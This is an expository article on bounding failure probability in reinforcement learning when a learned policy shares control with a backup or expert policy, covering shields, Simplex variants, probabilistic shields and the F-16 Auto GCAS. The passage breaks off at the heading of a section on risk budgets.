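# Bounding the probability of failure when a learned policy shares control with a backup or expert policy

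## Failure states, safe states and the probability of reaching them

In reinforcement learning, a program makes a series of decisions and learns from the results. The rule it learns for choosing actions is called a policy. Some actions can do permanent damage, such as driving a robot off a ledge or making a gas turbine vibrate until it breaks apart. A common safeguard is to pair the learned policy with a second one. The learned policy, still in training for the task, chooses most of the actions, and a backup policy can take over to steer the system to safety, with little regard for the task. In some arrangements the second policy is instead an expert policy, a human or a program that does the task competently but makes errors at some rate. Researchers look for handover rules that keep the probability of ever reaching an irreversible failure below a stated limit.

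### States, actions and policies

In the standard set-up described by Murphy (2024) in *Reinforcement Learning*, an agent interacts with an environment. The state is the situation at a given moment, such as a rover's position and battery charge. The agent's policy picks an action in each state, sometimes at random with fixed probabilities. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, a number that measures how well the step went. The agent aims to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

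A Markov decision process formalises this set-up. It consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after each action. It assumes the Markov property, which means that the chances of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2011, *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*). So if a policy's choice of action also depends only on the current state, one number per state is enough to give its probability of failing from then on.

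A learner usually starts without knowing the transition probabilities and has to try actions to find out what they do. The usual exploration methods are partly random. In ε-greedy exploration, for example, the agent takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008) pointed out in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* that no such method is safe, because the random component always leaves some chance of a damaging action.

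Geibel and Wysotzki object to discouraging failure with a large negative reward because the probability of failure can't be determined from the size of the penalty. In their example of a chemical plant, the reward is the plant's yield, and it seems wrong to them to measure an explosion that may kill people on the same scale. A learner that relies only on its own experience must also normally fail before the penalty can change its behavior.

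A backup policy is useful because it doesn't need to be good at the task, and one may already exist. Many industrial plants, for example, run on a basic controller that is safe but far from optimal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) assumes only that the backup policy is safe with high probability from the state where a run starts. Control engineers used a similar pairing of task and backup controllers, the Simplex architecture, before the idea entered reinforcement learning. Recent work still uses such pairings, and *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains a task policy and a backup policy side by side.

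### Absorbing states and the rover

A failure state is one that the system must not reach. It is usually modelled as absorbing, meaning that a system that enters it never leaves. Geibel and Wysotzki, for example, end a run as soon as it enters what they call an error state. This is partly a modelling choice, since a robot that falls over might get up again, but the run still counts as failed. Because a run can then fail at most once, assigning a cost of 1 to failure and 0 to everything else makes the expected total cost equal to the probability of failure. The problem then fits the framework of constrained Markov decision processes, which limit an expected cost.

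A safe absorbing state is one from which failure is no longer reachable, such as being docked or parked. This condition is strong enough to exclude a vehicle parked on a slope where it might still slide.

In a small invented example, a rover can be near its dock, far from it, in the dock, or crashed. Being in the dock is a safe absorbing state, and having crashed is the failure state. The backup policy steers the rover toward the dock. The learned policy has one action of interest, "explore".

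| Who acts | Rover is | What happens next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Backup policy | near | dock 0.99, crash 0.01 |
| Backup policy | far | near 0.98, crash 0.02 |
| Learned policy, "explore" | near | far 1 |
| Learned policy, "explore" | far | stays far 0.9, crash 0.1 |

### The equation for the failure probability

Fix a policy, and write u(s) for the probability that a run from state s ever reaches failure. Three rules determine it:

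- u(s) = 1 if s is a failure state;
- u(s) = 0 if s is a safe absorbing state;
- otherwise u(s) = Σ P(s, s′) · u(s′), where P(s, s′) is the chance of moving from s to s′ under the policy and the sum runs over all next states s′.

The last rule holds because a run that has not ended must take one more step, after which its chance of failing is that of the state where it lands. For the rover under its backup policy:

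u(near) = 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

u(far) = 0.98 × u(near) + 0.02 × 1 = 0.0098 + 0.02 = 0.0298

The second figure is slightly less than 0.02 + 0.01, because a rover that crashes on the way in from "far" never faces the risk at "near".

These rules can have more than one solution. If the rover's policy were to wait at "near" forever, the equation there would be u(near) = u(near), which every number satisfies, although the true failure probability is 0. *Chapter 3. Hitting times and Hitting Probabilities*, a set of lecture notes on Markov chains, gives a similar example in which any constant solves the equation on a group of states with no path to the target. The true probability is always the smallest non-negative solution. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that if the equation fixes only the value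 1 at the target, then "1 everywhere" solves it for any system. Setting u to 0 in the known safe states removes part of this ambiguity, but not the part caused by other states where a run can stay forever.

One way to find the smallest solution is to start with 1 in the failure states and 0 everywhere else, then apply the averaging rule repeatedly. After T rounds, the number at s is the probability of failure within T steps. From "far", the rover's figure is 0.02 after one round and 0.0298 after two, and it stays there because by then the rover has either docked or crashed. In general, the numbers never decrease from one round to the next. *On Piecewise Affine Reachability with Bellman Operators* (2025) states that, for the best and worst choice of actions, iteration from zero likewise converges to the smallest solution, which is the true optimal probability. If the process has no "end components",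 which are sets of states where some choice of actions can keep a run forever, the solution is unique and iteration converges to it from any starting point.

An upper bound is often enough, and Chatterjee and colleagues use a simple test for one. They guess a number between 0 and 1 for every state, with 1 at failure, and apply the averaging rule once. If no number goes up, every guess is at least the true failure probability for its state. For the rover, guesses of 0.02 at "near" and 0.04 at "far" pass because averaging lowers them to 0.01 and 0.0396. Lower bounds are harder because a guess that doesn't go down under averaging can still be too high. For the waiting rover, a guess of 1 at "near" doesn't go down, but the true probability is 0. A lower bound therefore also needs evidence that runs make progress towards the target.

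### Runs that end in neither failure nor safety

It is tempting to measure how often the system reaches safety and subtract from 1. But a run has three possible fates, so the correct identity is

P(failure) = 1 − P(reaches safety) − P(neither, ever).

The waiting rover never crashes or docks. Its probability of failure is therefore 0, but subtracting its probability of docking from 1 would give 1. Geibel and Wysotzki make the same point about earlier work in probabilistic planning, which defined safety as the probability of reaching a goal. That probability equals 1 minus the risk in tasks that always end at a goal or an error, but it can be smaller in tasks that continue indefinitely or can end in other states.

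Such runs occur in practice. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that some methods in its comparisons often kept costs down by staying in safe but unproductive regions instead of completing the task. The share of runs that reach the goal is a poor measure of how dangerous these methods are.

One minus the probability of reaching safety can overestimate the probability of failure but never underestimate it, so a lower bound on the probability of safe arrival also gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach, defining a state's value by safe arrival at a base set. A low probability of failure, however, does not show that the system will reach safety.

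The two measures agree when the probability that a run never ends is zero. A sufficient condition is that, for some fixed n and p > 0, a run from any state has at least probability p of ending within n steps. The probability that it is still going after k·n steps is then at most (1 − p)^k, which tends to zero as k grows. Papers often assume something of this kind. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) assumes that the agent always reaches a terminal state in finite time. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) assumes a fixed upper limit on the length of a run, and justifies it by the time-outs that most training set-ups impose. A time-out ends every run, but it also changes the quantity under study from the probability of ever failing to the probability of failing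 within the time limit.

### Failure within a horizon, failure ever, and discounted failure

Papers in this area use three measures of risk, and the same policy can score very differently on each. The first is the probability of failure within a chosen horizon of T steps. The second is the undiscounted probability of failure at any time, which is the u(s) defined above. The third is a discounted measure that counts a failure at step k as γ^k, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1.

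The table compares them for three cases that start at "far". In the first, the backup policy drives. In the second, the rover explores forever. The last column changes only the crash risk of exploring at "far", from 0.1 to 0.001 per step.

| Measure | Backup policy | Explore, risk 0.1 | Explore, risk 0.001 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Within 10 steps | 0.0298 | 0.65 | 0.01 |
| Within 100 steps | 0.0298 | above 0.999 | 0.095 |
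| Ever | 0.0298 | 1 | 1 |
| Discounted, γ = 0.99 | 0.0294 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

Discounting hardly affects the backup policy's risk, since that policy finishes in two steps. But in the last column, a rover that is certain to crash has a discounted risk of only 0.09. A crash at step 200 counts as 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and one at step 500 counts as less than 0.01. Simsir, Demiray and Oguz (2026) train with a discounted measure of this type in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*, and acknowledge that a smaller value can mean either that a violation is less likely or only that it would happen later.

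In *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability*, Li, Tang and Azizan (2026) interpret discounting as a probability of 1 − γ that the run stops after each step, whatever the system is doing. The run is still going at step k with probability γ^k, so the discounted measure is exactly the probability of failing before the run stops. With γ = 0.99, the stop comes after about a hundred steps on average. Wagener and colleagues give an equivalent description of their discounted constraint, as a weighted average of the safety probabilities over all horizons, with less weight on longer ones.

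The reason for accepting this distortion is mostly computational. Li and colleagues show that the discounted equations give a contraction, a map that brings any two guesses closer together each time it is applied, whereas the undiscounted ones generally do not. A contraction has a single solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any start. For the waiting rover, discounting changes u = u to u = 0.99u, whose only solution is the correct answer, 0.

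A discounted bound also limits the undiscounted probability of failure, but the limit weakens as the time horizon grows. Every failure within T steps counts for at least γ^T, so the probability of failure within T steps is at most the discounted value divided by γ^T. With γ = 0.99, a discounted bound of 0.01 guarantees a failure probability of at most about 0.075 over 200 steps. Over 500 steps the formula gives a number above 1, so it guarantees nothing. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for a fixed policy, discounting does not change which states have a positive value of safe arrival.

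Goodall and Belardinelli avoid the problem for their backup policy by using "eventual discounting", under which every violation counts the same whenever it occurs. This matches the plain meaning of failure probability, but it is not always the most informative measure, because any policy that runs forever with a constant positive risk per step, however small, has an undiscounted failure probability of 1. For a task with no natural end, it is usually better to measure the probability of failure within a stated horizon.

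### Early history

Hans and colleagues at Siemens introduced the backup policy in 2008 for use in industrial plants. Their definitions are absolute rather than probabilistic. A transition is fatal if its reward falls below a threshold, and a state is "supercritical" if no policy starting there is guaranteed to avoid a fatal transition. A "safety function" estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the agent tries an action and then hands over to the backup policy. They tested the idea on a simplified gas turbine, where more fuel gives more power but can cause a damaging hum. Above half fuel the hum grows at every step, and the controller can cut fuel only gradually, so damage is already unavoidable in many states that look harmless. In one experiment the backup policy was a simple hand-written fuel rule, and in another the program learned it from 324 transitions recorded from a teacher.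 Exploration stayed safe in both, though the agent could explore a smaller area with the learned backup policy. The paper gives no bound on the probability of failure and leaves open how to estimate the safety function's error.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, objected that most exploration algorithms assumed ergodicity, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other, when most physical systems would break long before that assumption became useful. They required instead that if someone recalled the agent at a random time, a return policy could bring it home with at least a chosen probability. This is stricter than avoiding a crash, because a rover stuck in a crater has not crashed but cannot return. Deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, so they enforced a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently.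 They also criticised Hans and colleagues for relying on a best estimate of the transition probabilities and ignoring its uncertainty. In a simulation on real terrain data from a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, the unconstrained explorer soon got stuck in a crater and reduced the uncertainty (entropy) of its height map by 3,214 units. With a required return probability of 0.98 the reduction was 7,680, and at 0.70 it was 35,975. An explorer that applied the 0.98 requirement to averaged transition probabilities, without allowing for uncertainty about them, did as badly as the unconstrained one.

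## How a backup policy certifies that a state is recoverable

Failure can become unavoidable before it happens, as in the gas turbine example of Hans and colleagues. A shield, the component that checks each proposed action, therefore has to establish whether the backup policy could still reach safety from the next state, not just whether that state is a failure state.

For some systems, a formula shows whether a state is recoverable. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a rover whose backup policy brakes as hard as it can. A rover moving at speed v with maximum deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop, so a state is recoverable if the nearest obstacle is farther away than that. Most systems have no such formula, so the shield has to simulate the backup policy instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive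 Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) sets out the basic version of this method.

### The check, step by step

At every step of a run:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model of the system to predict the next state.
3. From the predicted state, the shield simulates the backup policy for up to N steps.
4. If the simulation enters a terminal safe set without passing through a failure state, the system executes the proposed action.
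5. Otherwise the backup policy acts.

The terminal safe set contains no failure states and is invariant under the backup policy (a system that starts in the set and follows that policy never leaves it). The rover's dock is the simplest example. The check starts over at every step, so an intervention need not end the task. A robot that has begun to brake can speed up again as soon as the learned policy proposes an action that passes the check.

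In a version of the rover-and-dock example without chance, the backup policy never crashes and exploring from "far" always does. At "near", the learned policy proposes to explore. The predicted next state is "far", from which the backup policy reaches the dock in two steps, so with N = 2 the shield allows the action. At "far", the learned policy proposes to explore again, but the predicted next state is a crash, so the backup policy drives the rover back to "near" instead. With N = 1, the shield would have blocked the first trip too, although it was harmless. A short simulation therefore restricts the learned policy more but doesn't make the system less safe.

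### Why the rover never crashes

Bastani proves by induction that if the dynamics are deterministic and the model is exact, every state the system visits is recoverable. From a recoverable state, the backup policy would bring the system safely into the terminal safe set within N steps.

The run starts inside the terminal safe set, so its first state is recoverable in zero steps. Now take any later moment at which the current state is recoverable. There are two cases:

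- The proposed action passes the check. The simulation has shown that the predicted state is recoverable, and the system moves to exactly that state.
- The proposed action fails the check and the backup policy acts. Since the current state is recoverable, the backup policy has a safe path of k steps to the terminal safe set, with k no larger than N. If k is at least 1, the system moves one step along this path and has k − 1 steps left. If k is 0, the system is already in the terminal safe set and stays there.

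The next state is recoverable in both cases, and the same argument applies to the state after it. A recoverable state is never a failure state, so the run never fails.

The system must start in a recoverable state, because the backup policy can only follow a safe path if one exists. Bastani assumes a start inside the terminal safe set, although any recoverable state would do. The terminal safe set must be invariant for the case where k is 0, because if the rover could roll out of its dock, the backup policy would have no certified path left. The predictions must also be exact, since the system has to land where the model predicted and the backup policy's real path has to match the simulated one.

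The proof requires no assumptions about the learned policy, which can be untrained or change during a run. The proof also holds on a slow computer. If an action's simulation runs out of time, the shield can reject the action because the backup policy already has a safe path from the current state.

### Finding an invariant set

Engineers usually build the terminal safe set from states in which the system can rest, such as a walking robot standing still or a quadcopter hovering. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists equivalents for vehicles that can't stop, such as circling for a fixed-wing aircraft and certain orbits for a spacecraft.

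Resting states can be unstable. A pole balanced on a cart stays up if it is perfectly vertical and motionless, but the slightest push topples it. Bastani therefore uses a simple feedback controller to hold the pole up, and computes a region around the balance point in which this controller provably succeeds. A second controller, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the system towards the region from farther away. This second controller needs no proof, because poor performance only reduces the number of states that pass the check, and those that pass are still recoverable.

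In Bastani's experiment, the cart had to move right while keeping the pole within 0.15 radians of vertical. Over 200 steps, the length of the training runs, the learned policy was safe even without a shield and travelled farther than the shielded version. Over 1,000 steps, almost none of the states the unshielded policy visited were safe, while the shielded system stayed safe throughout. A third version, with only the balancing controller as its backup, was also safe but hardly moved, because it could never leave the small region around the balance point.

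The alternative to simulation is to compute the whole recoverable region in advance. Checking a state is then very fast, but according to Hobbs and colleagues, the computation can become intractable for systems with many state variables, and the result may greatly underestimate the true region. Simulation only has to check the current state, but its prediction errors tend to grow with the length of the simulated path. Many designs combine the two methods because a larger precomputed terminal set allows a shorter simulation.

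### Simplex and its variants

In the original Simplex architecture, engineers verify the backup controller and the switching rule before the system runs, but leave the task controller unverified. Phan and colleagues note that once this version switches to the backup controller, it never switches back.

Verifying a backup controller in advance is difficult if it is a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need to verify it. At each step the backup controller proposes a sequence of commands, beginning with the task controller's chosen command. A decision module checks whether the sequence keeps the system safe forever, assuming that the last command repeats indefinitely. If it does, the module stores it in place of the old sequence; otherwise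 the module continues with the old one. The induction works as before, because what remains of a safe sequence after one command is still safe. The backup controller can therefore produce an unsafe sequence, or none at all, without causing a failure. The system still needs a safe sequence at the start, an accurate model and a correct decision module.

The Black-Box Simplex experiments simulated F-16s flying towards the centre of a circle from evenly spaced points on its edge. The backup controller was a set of neural networks for collision avoidance, adapted from a system that engineers had analysed mostly with two aircraft. With three aircraft, the networks alone let two of them come within 175 feet of each other. Under Black-Box Simplex, with a required separation of 1,500 feet, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With fifteen aircraft it was 1,500.5 feet, and the networks alone again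 failed. Both systems kept four aircraft safe. Black-Box Simplex changed their routes much less, with a closest approach of 1,600 feet, compared with 5,342 feet for the networks alone.

Phan and colleagues' own version, Neural Simplex, retrains the learned policy while the backup policy is in control, then hands control back. The condition for handing back is stricter than the one for taking over, because otherwise control could switch back and forth at every step. In their rover experiment, the backup policy takes over a rover moving at full speed when the nearest obstacle would be less than 0.41 metres away, and it hands back control only when the distance is at least 0.81 metres. During retraining, the learned policy keeps proposing actions in simulation and receives a large penalty for each unrecoverable one.

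The backup policy took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which produced about 71,000 retraining updates. Phan and colleagues then tested the learned policy without its backup from 1,000 starting points. The number of runs in which it proposed an unrecoverable action fell from 100 before retraining to 8 afterwards, and the number in which it reached the target rose from 865 to 970.

The penalty seems to be essential. In a separate test with an inverted pendulum, a policy trained only on the safe actions that replaced its bad proposals still proposed an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while a policy trained with penalties for the proposals themselves did so in none.

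### Several backup policies

One backup policy may be able to recover from a state that another can't. A shield with several backup policies can therefore accept any state from which at least one of them reaches safety. The induction still holds, provided that the shield intervenes with a policy that passed the check for the current state.

Rabiee and Safari (2025), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, use this to enlarge the recoverable region during training. Their method, RLBUS, starts with a few hand-designed backup policies and trains a neural network as an additional one. Inside the terminal safe sets, the hand-designed policies always keep control. The network may be useless at first, but it can't shrink the region that the other policies already cover, and as it improves, it adds states to the recoverable region.

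RLBUS also intervenes more gently than a plain switch. It uses a control barrier function, which assigns each state a safety margin and limits how fast an action may reduce it. The shield chooses the permitted action closest to the proposed one, so a small correction is often enough. To calculate the margin, the shield simulates each backup policy and records the smallest clearance along its path, including how far inside a terminal safe set the path ends. The margin is the largest of these values. The simulation only covers separate instants, so the real system could leave the safe region between them. Rabiee and Safari rule this out by requiring a large enough minimum margin.

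One test of RLBUS used an inverted pendulum with two hand-designed backup policies, one holding it upright and the other holding it at 90 degrees. The task rewarded an angle of about 46 degrees, which was outside both policies' recoverable regions. With those two policies alone, training was safe but the pendulum could not reach the best position. After 100 episodes, the learned backup policy's recoverable region included that position. There were still no safety violations, and the returns were higher. The dynamics in this test were deterministic and known. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) keeps the N-step definition of a recoverable state but uses a statistical model of the dynamics.

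### When the dynamics are random

Once the chance of a crash is restored, the rover's backup policy reaches the dock from "far" with probability about 0.97. So "far" counts as recoverable if the required probability is 0.95, but not if it is 0.98. A single simulation isn't enough to determine whether "far" meets either requirement, because about 97 in 100 simulations will end in the dock whichever one applies.

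Li and Bastani (2019), in *Robust Model Predictive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Dynamics*, use simulations to check whether a state is recoverable. They assume that the designer knows the system's normal behaviour and the distribution of the random disturbances. The backup controller plans a path to a resting state. The shield then simulates M attempts to follow the path, each with its own random disturbances. For every time point, it fits a box around the sampled deviations from the path, giving a range for each state variable. A state passes if all the boxes, placed along the planned path, lie within the allowed states and the last one lies inside the terminal safe set.

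The resulting guarantee contains two probabilities. One, ε, is about the dynamics: even if the boxes are good, a real run can meet an unusually large disturbance and leave them. The other, δ, is about the samples: the simulated attempts may have been unrepresentative, so that the boxes are too small and the shield approves a state that it should have rejected. For a system with n state variables, Li and Bastani show that

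M ≥ (n · ln(2eM/n) + ln(4/δ)) / ε²

samples are enough for one time point. Adding up the errors over all N + 1 time points gives the full statement. With probability at least 1 − (N + 1)δ over the samples, a state that passes is one from which the backup controller succeeds with probability at least 1 − (N + 1)ε.

The number of simulated runs required depends much more on ε than on δ. With four state variables and both probabilities at 0.01, the formula requires about 600,000 runs. Reducing δ to one in 100 million raises this only to about 750,000, but halving ε more than quadruples it. The true requirement is roughly twice what the formula gives, because the proof takes the VC dimension (a measure of complexity) of n-dimensional boxes to be n, when the textbook value is 2n.

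In their experiments, Li and Bastani estimated the safety margins from far fewer samples, 1,500, for which the formula gives an ε of about 0.16 per time point when δ is 0.01. Over seven time points the total exceeds 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. They also computed the boxes only once, from a single starting state, and estimated the terminal safe set by sampling. They acknowledge that these two shortcuts break the theoretical guarantee. The shielded system still stayed safe in every test, on a cart-pole and on two simulated vehicles among obstacles, though on the hardest task the chance of reaching the goal fell by about 20%. These results are evidence that the backup controller is good, but they don't test the theorem.

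Even with enough samples, the theorem covers only one step at a time. If the current state is recoverable, the next one very probably is too. But every step brings a new chance of a large disturbance, and these small risks add up over a run.

### What a cautious backup costs

A backup policy that ignores the task can keep a system safe but prevent it from completing the task. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Banerjee, Rahmani and colleagues measure this effect as "recovery regret", the reward lost by taking the backup policy's action instead of the best available one, averaged over the states where the backup policy steps in.

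Their alternative is a planner that takes over when a proposed action fails the check. It searches for a sequence of five actions that earns as much reward as possible while passing only through recoverable states. It uses the learned policy's estimate of future reward to account for what happens after the fifth action. The system executes the first action and then repeats the whole process. If the planner finds no such sequence, the ordinary backup policy acts. The same safety proof applies, since every planned state has passed the same check. In theory, the recovery regret shrinks exponentially as the planner looks further ahead, given enough search time.

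The comparison covered thirteen simulated tasks. In five, nothing in the environment moved, and neither version of the shield had to intervene after training. In the other eight, the agent had to avoid moving obstacles or pass through gaps in rotating walls. Some results from this harder group:

| Task and vehicle | Interventions per episode: ordinary backup | With planner | Return: ordinary backup | With planner |
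| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moving obstacles, free acceleration | 144.1 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 13.2 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled | 144.9 | 105.2 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| One rotating wall, free acceleration | 0.2 | 0.1 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Two thick rotating walls, free acceleration | 239.8 | 24.2 | −0.9 | 13.0 |
| Two thick rotating walls, two-wheeled | 106.2 | 18.4 | 8.5 | 13.0 |

The paper's results table shows an average of 21 interventions per episode with the planner and 90 without it across all eight tasks. The difference matches the 76% reduction that Banerjee and colleagues report in their introduction, but elsewhere in the text they give the averages as 24.7 and 124.1.

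With the ordinary backup policy, the agent in the rotating walls environment approached the first gap, the shield pushed it back, and it tried again. It rarely got through, so it had little chance to learn what to do on the other side. In many cases the number of interventions rose during training, because the agent learned to head more directly for the goal and so met the same obstacle more often. The planner found ways through the gaps, and the agent then learned from them.

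The planner took about 0.4 seconds per step when the shield intervened, which is too slow for many robots, although the code was unoptimised and ran on a single processor core. The method also needs a perfect, deterministic model.

### A deployed example: the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter applies the same idea with a human pilot in place of the learned policy. It addresses accidents in which an unconscious, disoriented or distracted pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these accidents.

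The backup policy is a single manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft until its wings are level, then pulls up at 5g. The computer keeps predicting the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. As Hobbs and colleagues describe it, the system takes over when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, meets the terrain. It flies the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the ground, then returns control to the pilot.

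In May 2016, a student pilot flying over Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while the instructor shouted over the radio for the student to recover. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering with the pilot. One test pilot thought that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, leaving them with no protection. To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground and begin a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last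 possible moment. This leaves little room for prediction error, which the safety buffers have to absorb.

*Auto GCAS* (Lockheed Martin) credits the automatic ground collision avoidance system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* (Air Force Research Laboratory) counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of deaths from ground collisions. The counts include only successes, so they don't give a probability of failure. The system was still in service in March 2026, when the U.S. Air Force published photographs of technicians maintaining its components, under the title *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system*.

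Auto GCAS does not meet the conditions of the induction proof. Its terrain map and flight model are approximate, and clearing one hill does not put the aircraft in a state from which it can never crash. The backup is also sometimes unavailable, because the automatic recovery is designed not to start during landing or aerial refuelling, when the aircraft is flying too slowly, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed.

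## Why step-by-step checks let risk add up, and how risk budgets cap it

When the dynamics are random, a system can fail almost surely in the long run even if its shield allows only low-risk actions. Suppose the rover's shield allows an action if taking it and then following the backup policy leads to failure with probability at most 0.03. At "near", the learned policy proposes to explore. Exploring would move the rover to "far", where the backup policy's failure probability is 0.0298, so the shield allows it. Exploring again from "far" would have a failure probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0298, or about 0.127, so the shield blocks it. The backup policy then tries to drive the rover back to "near" and succeeds with probability 0.98.

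The rover is now back where it started, so the same checks give the same results and the loop repeats. The chance of surviving n loops is 0.98^n, which is 0.49 for 35 loops and 0.13 for 100. If the rover never stops looping, it is certain to crash, even though every action the shield approved had a risk below 0.03.

Each check's figure of 0.0298 is correct if the backup policy keeps control until the rover docks, but the learned policy takes over again at "near" and starts another trip. The deterministic shields of the previous section avoid this problem because each action they approve adds zero risk, so the total stays at zero. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because the shield blocks every trip if the threshold is below 0.0298 and allows any number of trips otherwise. To stop the loop, the shield would have to track how many trips the rover has already made.

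### Early probabilistic shields

The first shields for reinforcement learning aimed to rule out failure completely. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, argued that this is often too strict, because in a random environment there may be no policy that never fails. Their shield first works out, for each available action, the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve afterwards. It then compares each action with the safest one in the same state and allows it if

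δ × (risk of this action) ≤ (risk of the safest action),

where δ is a number between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, an action may be at most twice as risky as the safest one. With δ = 1, only the safest actions remain. The comparison is relative because in some states every action is dangerous, and a fixed threshold would leave the agent with nothing to do.

They tested the shield on the game Pac-Man and on service robots in a warehouse. They built the model by counting how the ghosts or the other robots moved in small layouts and converting the counts into probabilities. A model checker, a program that computes failure probabilities exactly, then analyzed a reduced model that left out the rewards and was at least ten orders of magnitude smaller than the full one. Shielded agents violated safety less often and needed far fewer episodes to learn.

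For the rover, δ = 0.3 reproduces the loop. The shield allows exploring at "near", which is about three times as risky as docking, and blocks exploring at "far", which is more than four times as risky as driving back. Jansen and colleagues prove that the shield leaves the lowest achievable failure probability unchanged, because it never removes the safest action. However, a learner that keeps choosing the riskier permitted actions can have a much higher failure probability.

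The relative rule also fails when some action has zero risk. Every risky action is then infinitely worse by comparison, so the shield blocks it for any δ above 0. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) found this on all their benchmarks in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. They also tested a version that allows an action if it adds at most a fixed amount of risk. On many benchmarks, this version blocked either every risky action or none. In a power-management task, it left a reward-seeking agent's failure probability at 0.479 when the limit was 0.01.

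### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Heck and colleagues want a shield to be both safe and fully permissive. It is safe if every policy, after the shield filters its actions, fails with at most a given probability. It is fully permissive if it never changes a policy that already meets that limit. When the limit is zero, the classical shield, which allows only the safest actions, has both properties. For every limit strictly between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a small process in which no shield can have both.

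The proof uses a fair coin toss that sends the system left or right, with the limit on failure probability set at 0.5. On each side, one action is harmless and the other leads to certain failure. A policy that takes the harmful action on only one side, whether left or right, fails with probability 0.5, which is within the limit. A fully permissive shield must allow both of these policies, so it must allow the harmful action on both sides. But then it also allows a policy that takes the harmful action on both sides, which always fails. The shield can't distinguish these policies because, when the system is on the left, it has no information about what the policy would have done on the right.

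So a shield has to assume something about the paths the run did not take. An "optimistic" shield assumes that the policy would have chosen the safest actions there. It adds up the extra risk along the current path, weighting each amount by the probability of reaching that point. This shield never interferes with a policy that meets the limit, but it isn't safe. In the coin example, it counts a risk of 0.5 × 1 on either side, so it accepts the harmful action on both, and the policy fails every time. A "pessimistic" shield assumes the most dangerous actions on the other paths. It is safe, but it blocks the harmful action on both sides, and in the experiments it allowed barely more than the classical shield.

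A better shield for the coin example, which is still safe, allows the harmful action on either the left or the right, but not both. Heck and colleagues call such a shield "saturated" because it can't allow any more policies without breaking the limit. They prove that a saturated shield always exists and describe a way to approach one. Their program starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through a log of an agent's choices. It permits each choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then allow still meets the limit. The result depends on the order of the log, since permitting a useless choice early can leave too little of the allowed risk for a later one.

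The program can also build the list while the agent is running, but it must wait until the end of each run to update the list. In the coin example, a shield that updated the list during a run would allow the harmful action on the left, because that is safe as long as the right stays blocked. In another run that started from the same list and landed on the right, the shield would allow the harmful action there, on the assumption that the left stays blocked, so every run would end in failure.

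The table gives their results for a reward-seeking agent in a drone delivery task. Without a shield, it failed with probability 0.240.

| Shield | Failure probability, limit 0.05 | Actions allowed | Failure probability, limit 0.2 | Actions allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safest actions only | 0.000 | 21% | 0.000 | 21% |
| Fixed threshold on added risk | 0.001 | 21% | 0.240 | 100% |
| List built from a log | 0.050 | 26% | 0.200 | 66% |
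| List built between runs | 0.049 | 25% | 0.160 | 54% |
| List from a log, current state only | 0.000 | 21% | 0.054 | 24% |

The last shield ignores the path that led to the current state, so it has to treat the rover's first trip and its thirty-fifth alike. This usually makes it much stricter than the others. It is sometimes less strict, because a rule about a state covers more situations than a rule about a path and so needs less data. In the same drone task, with a limit of 0.2 and an agent that acted at random, this shield allowed 81% of actions and the others allowed 72%.

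### Giving each step a share of the budget

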